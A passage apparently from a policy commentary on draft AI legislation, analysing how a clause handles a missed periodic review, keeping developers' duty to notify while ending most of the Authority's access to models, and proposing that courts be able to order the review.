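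Paragraph 7 addresses the most likely failure, which is that nobody does the review. If the whole section expired without one, developers would gain by obstructing the review, and the public would lose even the list of large models. If the whole section stayed in force, the Authority would lose nothing by being late. Under the draft, a missed review ends most of the Authority's access to models, which it presumably wants to keep, but the duty to notify, which is a small burden, remains. An administration that opposed the law could still stop most testing by never publishing a review, so legislators should also let a state attorney general or a covered developer ask a court to order one.
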